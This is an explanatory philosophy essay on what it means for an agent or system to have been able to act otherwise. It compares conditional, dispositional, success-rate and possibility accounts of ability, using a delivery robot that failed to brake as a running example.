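# What a system was able to do: counterfactual and causal accounts of ability

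## What are we asking when we ask what a system could have done?

An ability is a power to act, such as the power to walk, to speak French or to stop before hitting an obstacle. People and machines keep their abilities while they are not using them, so someone sitting in a chair is still able to walk. This is why we often ask about ability after something has gone wrong, such as whether the driver could have braked or the lifeguard could have reached the child. Philosophers disagree about what would make the answer yes. The conditional analysis holds that a system is able to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. Other accounts treat ability as a kind of possibility, or base it on what would have happened in altered circumstances or on what follows when someone sets one part of a causal model by hand.

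Much of the literature comes from the debate over free will and blame. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* defends the traditional view that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if, on some occasion, they were able to act otherwise. The argument starts from a person who is deciding between two acts, X and Y, and ought to do X. "You ought to do X" is then the right answer to the person's question about what to do, and it can be right only if the person is able to do X.

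In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the traditional view with a story that *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle, 2010) retells. A scientist named Black hides a device in Jones's brain that will force Jones to go through with a murder if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so the device stays idle, and he kills the Mayor. Many readers blame Jones even though the device seems to have left him no alternative. If they are right, blame does not settle what a person was able to do, and we have to answer the question of ability separately.

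### A collision

In a simple example, a delivery robot is moving down a dry warehouse aisle at 2 metres per second, with a trolley 3 metres ahead. At that speed, its brakes stop it in 1 metre on a dry floor but need 4 metres on oil. The robot has a detector, a program that scores each camera image for how likely it is that something is in the way, and it brakes only if the score reaches 0.8. Dim light keeps the score at 0.6, so the robot hits the trolley without braking.

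At that speed the robot reached the trolley in a second and a half. It could stop within a metre, so a brake signal at any point in the first second would have been early enough.

The robot's performance is what it actually did, which was to drive on. Performance is weak evidence of what a system is unable to do. Beebee (2003) points out in *Local Miracle Compatibilism* that people take themselves to be able to raise a hand or drink some water whatever they end up doing. Performance can also mislead us about what a system is able to do. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in one thin sense, but had no control over it. Whittle requires a reliable connection between circumstances and outcome, so clearing a five-foot bar once by luck does not make someone able to clear it.

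A tendency is also different from an ability. If the maintenance log shows that the robot brakes for nearly every trolley it meets, then the robot is disposed to brake, much as a glass is disposed to break when dropped. Tendencies and abilities often go together, but a man who always takes the stairs is still able to take the lift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action, so a glass has dispositions but no abilities. Whether a robot has abilities in this sense is debatable, since "agent" and "action" are vague terms. But people ordinarily say that a lift can carry eight people, and the puzzle about the collision arises whether or not the robot has a mind.

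Some things could merely have happened to the robot. A worker could have pulled the trolley out of the aisle, or the battery could have died two metres earlier. Either event would have prevented the collision, but neither is something the robot was able to do. The fact that an event was possible is therefore not enough to show that the robot was able to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) makes the same point with a reader who is able to get up and fetch a cup of tea but is not able to teleport to Jupiter, though that too is possible in theory.

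### The swimmer tied to a chair

The word "ability" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Whittle separates them with a case she calls Bound Ben. Ben is an excellent swimmer. Someone has tied him to a chair beside a lake, and he watches helplessly while a child drowns.

Ben has not forgotten how to swim, and nothing has happened to his arms or lungs. Over a suitable range of occasions, he swims if he tries. This is a general ability, which is what a system can do across such a range, whether or not it has the opportunity now. But it would be absurd to blame Ben for the child's death because he has this general ability. Whittle argues that the ability that matters to blame is the ability to swim while tied to a chair, and that we test for it by considering only occasions on which he is tied up and asking whether he swims in a suitable proportion of them when he tries. He does not, so he lacks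 the specific ability, which is the ability to do something on a particular occasion in the circumstances of that occasion.

Whittle calls the pair "global" and "local", and treats them as the ends of a scale. Near the local end, an investigator holds a few circumstances fixed, such as the ropes, and lets the rest vary. At the very end, which she calls "all-in", the investigator holds fixed every relevant detail of the agent and the surroundings. Having an ability at one end does not guarantee having it at the other. Sally can sing, but freezes whenever her aunt is in the room. A poor jumper may clear five feet every time in one very unusual set of conditions and fail everywhere else. "A suitable proportion" has no fixed value, since what counts as being able to run fast in a playground would not count at the Olympics.

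An ability can also be general in two senses, which Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, distinguishes with the example of Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while one particular song is playing. His ability is general in the sense that he keeps it when the room is silent and he has no opportunity to use it. It is still very narrow, because it covers only one kind of circumstance. Similarly, the robot keeps its ability to stop for trolleys while it is locked in a cupboard overnight, but "it can stop for trolleys" doesn't specify in what light or on which floors it can do so.

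### The puzzle

Did the robot, on the evening of the collision, have the specific ability to stop?

One investigator says the robot could not have stopped. Its program brakes at a score of 0.8 or more, and the score was 0.6. Given the same reading, the same program would drive on every time. Another investigator says it could have, because it had as good a chance to stop as any robot could. The brakes worked, the floor was dry, nothing was holding the wheels, and the robot had 3 metres to stop when it needed only 1.

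Both descriptions are accurate. Ben's case is of limited help because his obstacle, a rope, is plainly outside him, while the robot's obstacle is partly the lighting and partly its own threshold. J. L. Austin, whose account of "can" Kittle discusses, distinguished using the word to say that someone has an ability, that they have an opportunity, or, in the "all-in" sense, that they have both. If all-in ability is ability plus opportunity, the robot seems to have had it, unless dim light counts as a missing opportunity. If it means being able to act with everything held as it was, the robot did not have it. Kittle complains that Austin never made clear which of these he meant.

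### Possible worlds and determinism

Philosophers state the disagreement more exactly in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the actual world is the way they did go. Something is possible if it happens in at least one possible world and necessary if it happens in all of them. David Lewis believed that the other worlds are as real as this one. Hardly anyone agrees with him, but the method works just as well if we treat the worlds as descriptions.

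The investigator who says no is in effect considering only worlds that match the actual one completely up to the moment of the reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism roughly as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. If determinism is true, any world with our laws and our past up to the reading also contains the collision. The robot illustrates the point without any claim about the universe, because its braking rule alone determines that it drives on after a reading of 0.6.

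Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism would leave people unable to do otherwise, think that only these exactly matching worlds count. They do not deny that people have general abilities. Whittle quotes one of them, Peter van Inwagen, as saying that determinism may bear on whether someone can speak French on a particular occasion, but not on whether that person is a French-speaker. Compatibilists consider a wider set of worlds, including some in which the past or the laws differ a little from the actual ones.

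The strict test hides the difference that an engineer investigating an accident most wants to know about. Suppose the floor had been oily that evening, so that the robot would have hit the trolley even if it had braked the instant it came within 3 metres. Better detection would have prevented the crash on the dry floor but not on the oily one, yet the strict test returns "could not have stopped" for both. Loosening the test without limit hides the same difference. If the floor may vary as well as the score, then the robot on oil "could have stopped" too, because the floor could have been dry.

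### What would have happened

We can express the difference between the two floors with a counterfactual conditional, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. The conditional "if the robot had braked at 3 metres, it would have stopped 2 metres short of the trolley" is true on the dry floor and false on the oily one.

Counterfactual statements differ from ordinary "if" statements about what did happen. Someone who knows about the crash and the dry floor, but has not yet read the log, may rightly say, "If the robot braked in good time, the brakes were faulty." This is a guess about what happened that evening. The counterfactual "If the robot had braked in good time, the brakes would have been faulty" is false, because the brakes were fine.

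In 1947, Nelson Goodman explained why it is hard to say what makes a counterfactual true. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit," we assume that there was oxygen in the room, that the match was dry, and other conditions, with no obvious end to the list. We cannot assume that every actual fact would still hold, because one of those facts is that the match did not light.

The answer that still shapes the field comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, whom Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, calls arguably the most important philosophical influences on current linguistic work on the subject. In the simplest form of the rule, given in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a counterfactual is true if the rest of the statement is true in the most similar world to ours where the "if" clause is true. Where several worlds tie for most similar, Lewis's version requires the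 rest to be true in all of them. For the robot, the relevant worlds are those in which it brakes and as little else as possible has changed. In those worlds, the floor is still dry, the brakes still work, the trolley has not moved, and the robot stops in time.

The rule also explains why adding a detail can change whether a counterfactual is true. "If the robot had braked, it would have stopped in time" is true of the actual evening, while "if the robot had braked and there had been oil on the floor, it would have stopped in time" is false. These judgments are consistent because we evaluate the second statement in more distant worlds.

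The answer then depends on what "similar" means, and everyday resemblance is the wrong standard. Suppose the robot brakes, a cable snaps, and the robot still hits the trolley. By the next morning, that world looks more like ours than one with an undamaged trolley does. By that standard, braking would never have helped. A usable standard has to give more weight to the working brakes and the dry floor than to the outcome. The right standard also depends on context. W. V. Quine's example was Caesar in command in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb, if we are discussing his ruthlessness, or catapults, if we are discussing the weapons he knew. The robot might have braked because the light was better and the score higher, or the brake signal might simply have arrived with the score still at 0.6. Philosophers disagree about whether a counterfactual should change earlier events, as the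 first version does.

Even a well-supported counterfactual does not establish what the second investigator claimed. "If it had braked, it would have stopped" implies that the brakes and the floor were good enough to stop the robot, but the robot may still have been unable to brake.

### Safe behaviour and the goal

The claim that a system "could have done otherwise" is also incomplete until we specify what else it could have done. The two most important versions are that it could have behaved safely, which for the robot means not hitting anything, and that it could have obtained its goal.

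Suppose the robot is taking a parcel to a bay at the far end of the aisle. The trolley is heavy and fills the aisle from side to side, and there is no other route. If the second investigator is right that the robot was able to brake, then it could have behaved safely. But it could not have achieved its goal, because braking would have left it in front of the trolley with the parcel still on board, and driving on got it no further.

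With oil on the floor, braking at 3 metres no longer prevents the collision. But if the heavy trolley is also swapped for an empty one that rolls aside when bumped, the robot can knock it clear, carry on and deliver the parcel. The robot could then have achieved its goal, but from that distance it could not have behaved safely.

We therefore learn little about the robot's ability to make deliveries from testing its brakes, or about its ability to avoid collisions from its record of prompt deliveries. For each ability, we also still have to decide what to hold fixed. If a worker had moved the heavy trolley, the robot would have avoided a crash and delivered the parcel, but that is a fact about what the worker could have done.

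## Does "able to" mean "would succeed if it tried"?

A natural way to decide whether the robot was able to stop is to ask what would have happened if it had tried. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, traces this idea to David Hume, who held in 1748 that we have the power to move if we may move when we choose to. In 1912 G. E. Moore turned Hume's suggestion into a counterfactual, holding that a person was able to act otherwise if he would have done so had he chosen to.

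Moore's proposal suited compatibilists. Even if it was determined long ago that a man would stay in his chair this morning, it may still be true that he would have stood up if he had chosen to. If that is all it takes to be able to stand up, his ability to do so is compatible with determinism.

Moore had in mind only the abilities that matter to free will. Philosophers in the 1960s extended the analysis to abilities of every kind, and most of them replaced "chose" with "tried", since people do many things without choosing to do them first. To try, in this sense, is to do on purpose whatever one takes to be needed, provided that the rest of the world cooperates. Trying is then not a separate mental event that comes before the action. It is the action itself, under a description that leaves open whether it succeeds. The resulting conditional analysis is:

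*S is able to φ if and only if S would φ if S tried to φ.*

Here S is the agent and φ is the act. We apply the rule for counterfactuals given earlier by looking at the most similar world in which S tries to φ and checking whether S succeeds there.

The analysis fits many everyday judgments. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) imagine Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. Her next dart might hit the bullseye, but we hesitate to say that she is able to hit it, just as we hesitate to say that she would hit it if she tried. She is very unlikely to say "The world is everything that is the case", but she is clearly able to, because she would succeed if she tried.

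### Failing at something you can do

In a case that Mandelkern and colleagues adapt from J. L. Austin, a skilled golfer called Jones has an easy shot onto the green. He takes the shot, a freak gust catches the ball, and he misses. Most of us would still say he was able to make the shot.

The conditional analysis implies that Jones was not able to succeed. He did try, and no world is more similar to the actual world than itself, so the most similar world in which he tries is the actual one, where he missed. The same reasoning applies to every failed attempt. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) points out that if you try to pick up a coin and it slips, a defender of the analysis has to say that you lacked the specific ability to pick it up.

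Some philosophers, including Robert Nozick, count a few other worlds as being as close to the actual world as it is to itself. Jaster explains that this doesn't help, because the actual world is still among the closest worlds, and the conditional is true only if the agent succeeds in all the closest worlds.

A defender who accepts the result, and says that nobody with Jones's swing could have made that shot in that wind, must also accept that no one could ever try and fail to do something he had the specific ability to do at the time.

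Trying can also cause failure. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and disrupt it. The analysis also gives odd results about what people cannot avoid. Mandelkern and colleagues describe a lift with two buttons that an electrician has wired the wrong way round, so that "1" leads to the basement and "B" to the first floor. John doesn't know this. If he tried to avoid the first floor, he would press "B" and arrive at the first floor, and if he tried to avoid the basement, he would press "1" and arrive at the basement. The analysis therefore implies that he can avoid neither the first floor nor the basement, though he will reach only one of them.

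### Being unable to try

Jones was able to do something that he tried and failed to do. Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm raised the opposite problem, in which someone would succeed if he tried but is still unable to do it. In Lehrer's version, someone offers a bowl of red sweets to Larry, whose phobia of them is so strong that nothing could induce him to take one. He seems unable to take one. But in the most similar world in which he tries, he does not have the phobia, and nothing else prevents him from picking up a sweet.

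Mandelkern and colleagues are not fully convinced that Larry would succeed if he tried, since he has a phobia. Vetter and Jaster discuss a case of Peter van Inwagen's that leaves less room for this doubt. Betty is in a coma and cannot raise her arm. She would have to be conscious to try to raise it, and if she were conscious, nothing would stop her arm from going up.

The robot is in much the same position, if trying to stop means sending a signal to the brakes. It would have stopped in time if it had sent the signal, but its program was not going to send it.

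The obvious repair is to add that the agent must be able to try, but this uses the word "able", which is what we wanted to explain. Chisholm proposed instead that nothing at the time should have made it causally certain that the agent would not try. This condition is too weak. Suppose there was a one in ten thousand chance that someone would ring a woman at five past one to say that she had won a car in a draw she had never heard of, and nobody rang. Nothing had made it certain that she would not try to claim the car at six minutes past, and if she had tried, she would have got it, yet claiming the car was not within her power.

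A defender of Moore's version, which analyses ability in terms of choosing, can avoid circularity by saying that choosing is a special kind of act and that the ability to choose needs its own account. The analysis is then incomplete. This reply is not available if trying is simply acting, because whether Larry is able to try is then the same question about ability that we started with.

### Masks and finks

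A mask is something that blocks the exercise of an ability without removing it. People who can do handstands still have the ability on a rocking boat, but they would fall over if they tried one there. Oil on the warehouse floor masks the robot's ability to stop within 3 metres. The brakes are as good as before, but they would not stop the robot within that distance.

A fink removes the power itself just as something would trigger it. In an example that Vetter and Jaster report, a live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when someone touches it, but a safety device will switch it off at the first touch. The wire has the disposition until then, but it would not conduct if someone touched it. A device that instead makes a dead wire live at a touch makes the conditional true of a wire that lacks the disposition. Thinking can be a fink for human abilities. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals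 and Agentive Modality*, suggest that people have some abilities only as long as they don't think too much about using them, and mention the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch and his "yips".

Bruce Aune suggested in 1963 that an agent that is able to do something would succeed if it tried and nothing interfered. But if "interfere" covers everything that could prevent success, then everyone is able to do everything. I would count as able to jump over a house, because only gravity interferes. If "interfere" covers only some of these things, we have to list them, and, as with Goodman's match, the list has no obvious end.

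A better reply separates general from specific abilities. Mandelkern and colleagues consider a vase in bubble wrap that its owner cannot currently remove. Dropping the vase now would not break it, so the conditional analysis correctly implies that the owner lacks the specific ability to break it that way. The owner still has the general ability to break it, because there would normally be no bubble wrap. Masks therefore show only that a single conditional about the present moment cannot capture a general ability. The distinction does not help with Larry, who lacks both the general and the specific ability to take a red sweet.

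### Abilities as dispositions

Simple conditionals fail for dispositions in the same way. A fragile glass in thick packing would not break if someone struck it. Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin concluded that abilities are a kind of disposition. As Vetter and Jaster state the view, an agent has the ability to φ if and only if it has the disposition to φ when it tries to φ. Dispositions depend mainly on a thing's lasting inner make-up, so the packing does not make the glass less fragile, and the rocking boat does not take away anyone's ability to do a handstand.

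People who cannot try remain a difficulty. Betty cannot try to raise her arm, yet she may well be disposed to raise it when she tries. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it cannot be in. In his example, a rubber ball nailed to a wall cannot fall, so it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objects that whether the ball is bouncy would then depend on the nail, and whether salt is soluble would depend on whether its container will open.

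Vihvelin gives a more elaborate answer, which depends on what the coma did. If it damaged the mechanism that raises Betty's arm, she has lost the disposition. If it left the mechanism intact but prevented her from trying, Vihvelin says, she has one of the dispositions that make up the ability but lacks others, such as those involved in choosing to raise her arm for a reason. Whether we call her able then depends on which of these dispositions we care about in the context.

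Vetter and Jaster reply that the coma could leave those other dispositions intact too. Suppose it stops Betty from having any mental states, but preserves every mechanism that would take her from one mental state to the next. She still has all the dispositions she needs to add 279 and 315 in her head, yet in a good sense she is unable to do sums while in the coma. They conclude that an able agent must, in one important sense, be able to start the action, and not just have the mechanisms that would complete it.

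The robot's machinery was also working, and the dim light merely kept its program from getting the input it needed. On the dispositional view, the robot was able to stop, but only in the sense that the comatose Betty is able to do sums.

The view also requires too much reliability. Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he almost always fails when he tries, so he is not disposed to succeed when he tries. Whittle and Clarke add that dispositions are at best general abilities. When Ben is tied up, he is still disposed to swim when he tries, but he lacks the specific ability to swim.

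### Counting successes

Jaster proposes that an agent is able to do something if it does it in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to.

Suppose there are 100 relevant situations in which Jones intends to reach the green, with small differences in the wind and the grass. He succeeds in 90 of them, and Milo succeeds in 15. If ability requires at least 80 successes, Jones is able to make the shot and Milo is not. A miss doesn't count against Jones's ability, because he is expected to fail in ten of the situations. A third player who succeeds in 60 might count as able in a friendly game, where 50 is enough, but not in a tournament, where the threshold is 80. We can assess more specific abilities by narrowing the range of situations. If Jones would succeed in only 20 out of 100 situations with the gust that caught the ball, he was not able to make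 the shot in that wind.

The drawback is that we have to decide which situations are relevant and what proportion is sufficient. Whether Larry counts as able to take a sweet depends on which situations we include. If he has his phobia in all of them, he never intends to take a sweet, so there is no proportion to calculate. The view therefore also has to require that he intends to take one in at least one relevant situation. But if we include situations in which he has lost the phobia, he succeeds in nearly all of those where he intends to take a sweet, and the view implies that he is able to.

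Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues against the idea that ability requires a minimum success rate. Ginger makes 10 per cent of her basketball free throws, and there is an even chance that she will take one now. The chance that she will score is therefore 5 per cent. But if someone asks how likely it is that she is able to score, the natural answer, he says, is 10 per cent, which is her chance of scoring if she tries. This answer is puzzling if ability requires a minimum success rate, because we already know Ginger's rate and should be certain either that it is high enough for her to be able to score or that it is too low.

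Mandelkern concludes from cases like this that any success at something the agent was trying to do, however lucky, shows that the agent was able to do it. This contradicts Whittle's claim that a lucky jump over a five-foot bar is not enough. It also contradicts Anthony Kenny, who said he could not spell "seize" because he could never remember whether it follows the "i before e" rule, even though he guessed right half the time. Some of the disagreement disappears when we separate the two kinds of ability, since one lucky dart does not make Susie able to hit bullseyes in general. On the remaining disagreement, Mandelkern relies on his own intuitions and some informal polling. Someone who favours a threshold can reply that people take his question to be about Ginger's chance of scoring if she shoots.

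### Trying something else

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but allow the agent to try something other than the act in question. Their act conditional analysis is:

*S is able to φ if and only if there is some practically available action A such that S would φ if S tried to do A.*

Jones was able to make the shot because the ball would have reached the green if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree. John is able to reach the basement because he would get there if he tried to press "1". David is able to breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper rather than to breathe normally.

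Whether an agent is able to do something then depends on which actions are practically available. Roughly, an action is available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way to achieve or avoid the goal. Larry could not reasonably decide to take a sweet, so taking one is not available to him. Availability also changes with the conversation. A man who plans to see a film can truly say that he is not able to come to dinner, and his friend can truly answer that he is, since he could skip the film.

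We can judge what is available to an agent either by what the agent knows (the subjective standard) or by all the facts (the objective standard). Jones didn't know a gust was coming, but he knew how to aim in such a gust, so he was able to make the shot only by the objective standard. Milo would probably have missed even with full information.

The account also separates reasons for a miss. Suppose the basketball player Stephen Curry knows everything relevant about a shot and misses because he is too tired to escape his defender. If nothing else he could have tried would have worked, he was not able to make that shot. If he instead misses through inattention, there may have been a more exact action, with a particular arc and spin, that would have worked but that he did not really try.

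The general version of the analysis requires that, in enough normal situations, some available action would bring success. This works badly where nothing counts as normal. In one of Kittle's examples, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Neither kind of music is normal for memorising cards. The analysis also works badly when the question is about abnormal conditions, as when an officer asks whether a bridge can hold a company marching in step. We could let "normal" mean whatever conditions the speaker has in mind, but then the speaker's intentions would determine which situations count, and normality would add nothing.

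A more serious objection concerns Larry. Kearl and Wallace change the case so that the person with the phobia, Mari, has a well-meaning therapist who has misled her into believing that she has no phobia. Given what she believes, she could reasonably decide to take a sweet. On the subjective standard, taking one is therefore available to her, and the analysis wrongly implies that she is able to do it. On the objective standard, the phobia counts among the facts and we can exclude the action, but we do so because Mari is unable to try it.

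Cases like Mari's refute the analysis unless practical availability guarantees that the agent is able to try. But if it does guarantee this, and trying is simply acting, then availability already fully explains being able to act, and the conditional is superfluous. Mandelkern and colleagues acknowledge a worry about circularity and reply that they want to clarify the meaning of "can", not define it in other terms. That is a reasonable aim for a theory of language, but it is little help to an investigator who wants to know whether the robot was able to send the signal.

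### The simplest actions

Kearl and Wallace trace the problem to basic actions, which are things an agent does without first doing anything else, such as raising an arm or deciding where to have lunch. We can explain Jones's ability to reach the green by his ability to aim to the right. But his ability to aim also needs explaining, and eventually we reach an act, such as trying to move his arms, that he is simply able to do. Conditional accounts assume this last ability without explaining it.

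Kearl and Wallace reject one possible defence, that trying is so easy that its possibility needs no explanation. They argue that trying cannot be both this easy and the foundation of everything else an agent is able to do. Taking the ability to try for granted also favours one side in the free will debate, because an incompatibilist doubts that a person in a deterministic world is able to try anything other than what he does try.

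They bring the same charge against David Lewis, who sketched a different account in notes published after his death. Lewis proposed that an agent is able to φ if some basic action would amount to φ-ing and there is no obstacle to doing it. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action even if things were a little different.

Lewis's proposal gives a definite answer about the robot if we treat sending the brake signal as its basic action. A slightly brighter lamp might have raised the score from 0.6 to 0.65, which is still too low. The dim light would have prevented the signal even if things had been a little different, so it was an obstacle, and the robot was not able to stop. If the score had been 0.79, a tiny improvement would have been enough, so the light would not have been an obstacle. The answer depends on how much counts as "a little". It also assumes that a program's sending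 a signal can be a basic action, and Kearl and Wallace say Lewis left that part unexplained.

Kearl and Wallace predict that new conditional accounts will probably fail, because all the earlier ones have. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, and it rests on only a handful of theories. The charge of circularity is stronger, because it applies to any account that explains the ability to act by what would happen if the agent tried, but doesn't explain the ability to try.

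### What would count as the robot's trying?

People say that things without intentions are able to do things. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that we can sometimes stretch the notion of trying, since we might say that a flower is trying to get as much light as possible. They also suggest that when we say a lift is able to carry 3,000 pounds, the person trying is the operator, who loads it and presses "up". These suggestions will not cover every case, because an asteroid heading for the Earth may be able to cause a mass extinction although nobody is in a position to use it.

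Lehrer's problem does not depend on phobias, or on minds, because it also arises for a thermostat. Suppose a thermostat closes a switch to turn on the boiler when its sensor reads less than 20 degrees, and call closing the switch "trying to heat the room". If the boiler is broken, the thermostat tries and fails. Now suppose the boiler works, but the sensor is mounted above a hot lamp and reads 22 degrees while the room is at 17. The switch stays open. If the thermostat closed it, the room would warm up, so the conditional analysis implies that the thermostat is able to heat the room. But the room will stay cold until somebody moves the sensor or the lamp.

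Under the conditional analysis, whether the robot was able to stop depends on what we count as trying. If trying to stop means sending the brake signal, the robot would have succeeded, so it was able to stop. But we could also say that the robot tries to avoid collisions whenever it checks its camera images for obstacles. It was doing that as it approached the trolley and still hit it, so on this reading it tried and failed, like Jones, and was not able to stop.

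We could also treat the robot like the lift, where a person does the trying. If a worker standing by with a remote stop button had pressed it, the robot would have stopped. But this mainly describes what the worker was able to do with the robot, and nobody could have stopped it this way on an evening when the warehouse was unattended.

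## Is ability a kind of possibility, and which facts must be held fixed?

We can also describe the collision without mentioning trying. In some possible worlds the robot stops before it reaches the trolley, and in others it doesn't. On a possibility account, the robot was able to stop if it stops in at least one of the worlds that count. The usual rule for deciding which worlds count is:

*S is able to φ if and only if S does φ in some possible world compatible with a chosen set of facts.*

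David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer wanted a single account of words like "can" and "must". On this account, something can happen if it is compatible with a certain set of facts, the ones we "hold fixed". Kratzer's view is that such a word keeps one core meaning and the context supplies the facts. "Hydrangeas can grow in this region" may be true where nobody has ever planted one, because the soil and climate are compatible with hydrangeas growing there. When we talk about abilities, the relevant facts usually concern the agent's make-up and surroundings.

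The conditional analysis is roughly a special case of this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It counts only the world most similar to ours among those in which the agent tries.

### Speaking Finnish

Lewis introduced his version in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) to solve a puzzle about a time traveller. Tim wants to kill his grandfather, who died in his bed in 1957. He travels back to 1920, buys a rifle and lies in wait one day in 1921. Tim is a good shot, the target is twenty yards away and there is no breeze, so by any ordinary standard Tim can kill his grandfather. But his grandfather lived, and nobody can change the past, so Tim cannot kill him.

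Lewis argues that "Lewis can speak Finnish" and "Lewis can't speak Finnish" are both true, because we hold different facts fixed in each case. An ape's larynx and nervous system rule out its speaking Finnish. Lewis's own larynx and nervous system do not, so if we hold only those facts fixed, he can speak it. If we also hold fixed that he has never learnt the language, he can't.

The robot's case works in the same way. Suppose we hold fixed only its brakes, its speed, the dry floor and the 3-metre gap. In some worlds compatible with those facts it brakes and stops, so it could have stopped. With oil on the floor it would need 4 metres, so there are no such worlds and it could not have stopped. This account distinguishes the two floors, unlike the strict test of matching the past exactly. The answer for the dry floor changes as we hold more facts fixed. In the table, "the program" means both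 the detector and the rule for braking.

| Facts added | Could it have stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Yes | In better light the score could have reached 0.8 |
| The dim light | Yes | A different program could have braked |
| The reading of 0.6 | Yes | A different program could have braked at 0.6 |
| The program and the dim light | No | The score stays at 0.6, and the program needs 0.8 |
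| The program and the reading | No | The program does not brake at 0.6 |

Neither the light nor the program alone rules out stopping. The investigator who said the robot could not have stopped held the program and the reading fixed, while the one who said it could have held only the hardware and the floor fixed.

A manager deciding whether to buy brighter lamps should let the light vary and hold the program fixed. An engineer who may rewrite the program should do the reverse. But if the program is part of the robot's identity, letting it vary is rather like giving the ape a human larynx. The engineer would learn what a modified robot could have done.

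### Limits on the choice of facts

James Van Cleve objected that if a man menaced by a crocodile wants to know whether he can escape, Lewis's account gives no final answer, only that he can relative to some facts and can't relative to others. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, reports this complaint and adds several of his own, including that we must leave out facts about the future. A passer-by with working hands can close a gate even if it will stay open all day, although that fact is incompatible with anyone's closing it. Lewis knew that we do not ordinarily count such facts. For the same reason, an investigator can't hold fixed the fact that the robot hit the trolley, since it would then follow that nothing could ever have gone differently.

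The fixed facts must also be relevant. Garrett notes that his own speaking Finnish is compatible with the fact about who is President, but it would be absurd to conclude that he can speak Finnish relative to that fact. He also reads Lewis as talking about logical compatibility, and points out that an ape's speaking Finnish doesn't contradict any description of its larynx. Adding the laws of nature to the fixed facts would rule out the ape's speaking Finnish.

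These restrictions still leave a choice about which facts to hold fixed. In an example from Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Alice is an expert in French cooking who has no vegetables in the house. She can make ratatouille if we are discussing her training, but not if we are deciding what to have for dinner. Van Cleve's man has a practical question too, like the one about dinner. He wants to know whether he can escape with the crocodile where it is and his legs as they are, so his situation makes the choice clear even though the rule does not.

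### Kenny's objections

In the 1970s Anthony Kenny argued that ability is not any kind of possibility, whichever facts we hold fixed. His first objection was that if ability were possibility given certain facts, people would be able to do whatever they actually do, because what actually happens is always compatible with the facts. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime, and Kenny denied that one lucky throw shows an ability to hit it.

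Someone who holds that ability is a kind of possibility can reply by leaving the actual world out of the worlds that count. The modal logic K permits this because it lacks the principle that whatever happens is possible. But then at least one of the "facts" we hold fixed must be false. For instance, we might hold fixed that the dart flies as this player's darts normally do, even though this one did not.

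That reply doesn't answer Kenny's second objection. Given a pack of cards, he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, but he couldn't pick out a red one on request, or a black one. On the possibility account, if he is able to pick a red or black card, he picks one in some world that counts. The card in that world is either red or black, so the account implies that he is able to pick a red card or able to pick a black one, when in fact he has neither ability. This follows even in K.

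Mark Brown's solution uses sets of worlds. Roughly, an agent is able to do something if it is in the agent's power to bring about one of a set of worlds, and the agent does the thing in every world in the set. Kenny has the power to draw a card, and in every world where he does, the card is red or black. No set within his power contains only worlds where it is red, or only worlds where it is black. This blocks the inference from being able to draw a red or black card to being able to draw a red one or being able to draw a black one, but "in the agent's power" must still be explained without appealing to ability again.

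Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and Possibility*, still uses single possible worlds but argues that statements about ability are ambiguous. On a weak reading, doing something by accident is enough to show that one is able to do it. A strong reading requires more, and the context also limits what counts as performing the act. He later illustrated the weak reading with people arguing about how far Ava, a mediocre darts player, can throw. If one of them thinks she can't even reach the wall, another can truly answer that she is able to hit any point on it, including the bullseye.

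### Does success show ability?

Boylan strengthens Kenny's case against the idea that success entails ability. He imagines a bad darts player who never misses the board, but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and vice versa. His next dart will land in one half or the other. If success entailed ability, he would be able to hit the top or able to hit the bottom, but he doesn't seem able to do either. If we divide the board into a million numbered regions, the dart will land in one of them, so by the same reasoning there would have to be a particular region he is able to hit, which is even harder to believe.

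But in the past tense, success seems to establish ability. Once the player has hit the bullseye, it is hard to deny that he was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." If "can't" implies "won't", then by ordinary logic "will" implies "can", so success entails ability.

Boylan resolves the conflict by allowing a statement about ability to be neither true nor false. Such a statement is true if at least one of the agent's available actions would settle that the agent succeeds, false if every available action would settle that the agent fails, and otherwise indeterminate. In his example of three players, Alice has a shot that always hits the bullseye, so "Alice can hit the bullseye" is true. Carol would miss the board whatever she did, so "Carol can hit the bullseye" is false. Billy has some throws that would certainly miss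 and others that might hit or miss, so "Billy can hit the bullseye" is indeterminate.

Billy may be about to hit the bullseye even though it isn't yet true that he can. If it were false that he can, all his available throws would miss, including the one he makes. This is why "can't" implies "won't" although "will" does not imply "can". After a lucky hit, the outcome is settled, and it becomes true that he was able to hit the bullseye on that throw.

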